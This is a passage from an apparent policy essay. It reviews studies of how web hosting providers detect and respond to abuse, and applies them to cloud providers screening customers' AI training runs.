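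*The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon, 2013) tested whether hosting companies would notice abuse on their own. The researchers set up vulnerable websites at 22 companies, including 12 of the most popular, and attacked them repeatedly. One attack installed a fake bank page, and another stole credit card numbers. Free tools could have detected most of the attacks, but the vast majority of the companies missed even simple signs. These companies missed them even though the attacks also harmed their own customers, the owners of the hacked sites.

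A simple warning can help a good deal. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore randomly chose which websites spreading malicious software to report to their owners and hosting companies. Some reports included details of the infection, while others included few.

| Report sent | Clean after 1 day | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed report | 32% | 62% |
| None | 13% | 45% |

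Reports with few details worked about as well as no report. The results count against the most pessimistic reading of the theory, in which companies ignore harm to outsiders whatever anyone tells them. With a detailed report, companies can skip the expensive part of screening, and they rarely lose a customer by removing an infected page. Refusing a training run does lose them a customer, so a warning alone would probably achieve less. But regulators or intelligence agencies that know something specific about a developer might still get results by telling the provider, as the *Guardian* did with Microsoft.

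Publicity can also work without naming individual customers. For *Improving Internet Security through Social Information and Social Comparison* (2013), Tang, Linden, Quarterman and Whinston chose some countries in which to publish rankings of the organisations whose networks sent the most spam, and compared the results with similar countries that had no rankings. The rankings reduced spam by about 16%, with a stronger effect on the largest senders. This suggests that reputation matters somewhat even when the victims are outsiders, which the studies of share prices didn't find. Cloud providers would be harder to rank, because a disaster caused by an AI model would be rare and hard to trace to a data centre, while spam arrives every day and anyone can count it. A regulator could instead publish which providers verify who owns their largest customers.

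Evidence on whether bad customers seek out lax companies is mixed. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues examined seven years of data on the servers that criminals used to control malware aimed at banks (*The Role of Hosting Providers in Fighting Command and Control Infrastructure of Financial Malware*, 2017). A hosting company's size explained about 71% of the differences in how many of these servers it had, and how quickly it shut them down explained only another 1%. Criminals apparently cared little how strict a company was, contrary to the prediction that customers refused elsewhere will gather at the most lenient provider.

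This is probably because when a hosting company shut down one of these servers, the criminals lost a few dollars and started another. A developer that loses its chips halfway through a $250 million training run loses months of work and has to find thousands of replacement chips, so it would have much more reason to choose a lenient provider at the start.

Some hosting companies make a business of leniency, but it isn't always profitable. In *Platforms in Everything* (2019), Noroozian and colleagues analysed records that Dutch police had seized from one such company, MaxiDed. It ran a marketplace that offered criminals servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, many of which presumably didn't know who the final customer was. Losing any one supplier would have made little difference to MaxiDed, but its profit margins were so thin that even slightly higher costs might have put it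 out of business.

Meta had a similar problem with its Chinese agencies, which sold access to smaller agencies that Meta knew little about. Resellers could also hide customers from a cloud provider. But a reseller buying for a frontier training run would have to negotiate for thousands of connected chips, and the supplier could ask who would use them. For smaller runs, a reseller could spread its purchases among many suppliers, as MaxiDed did, and none of them would have much reason to ask.
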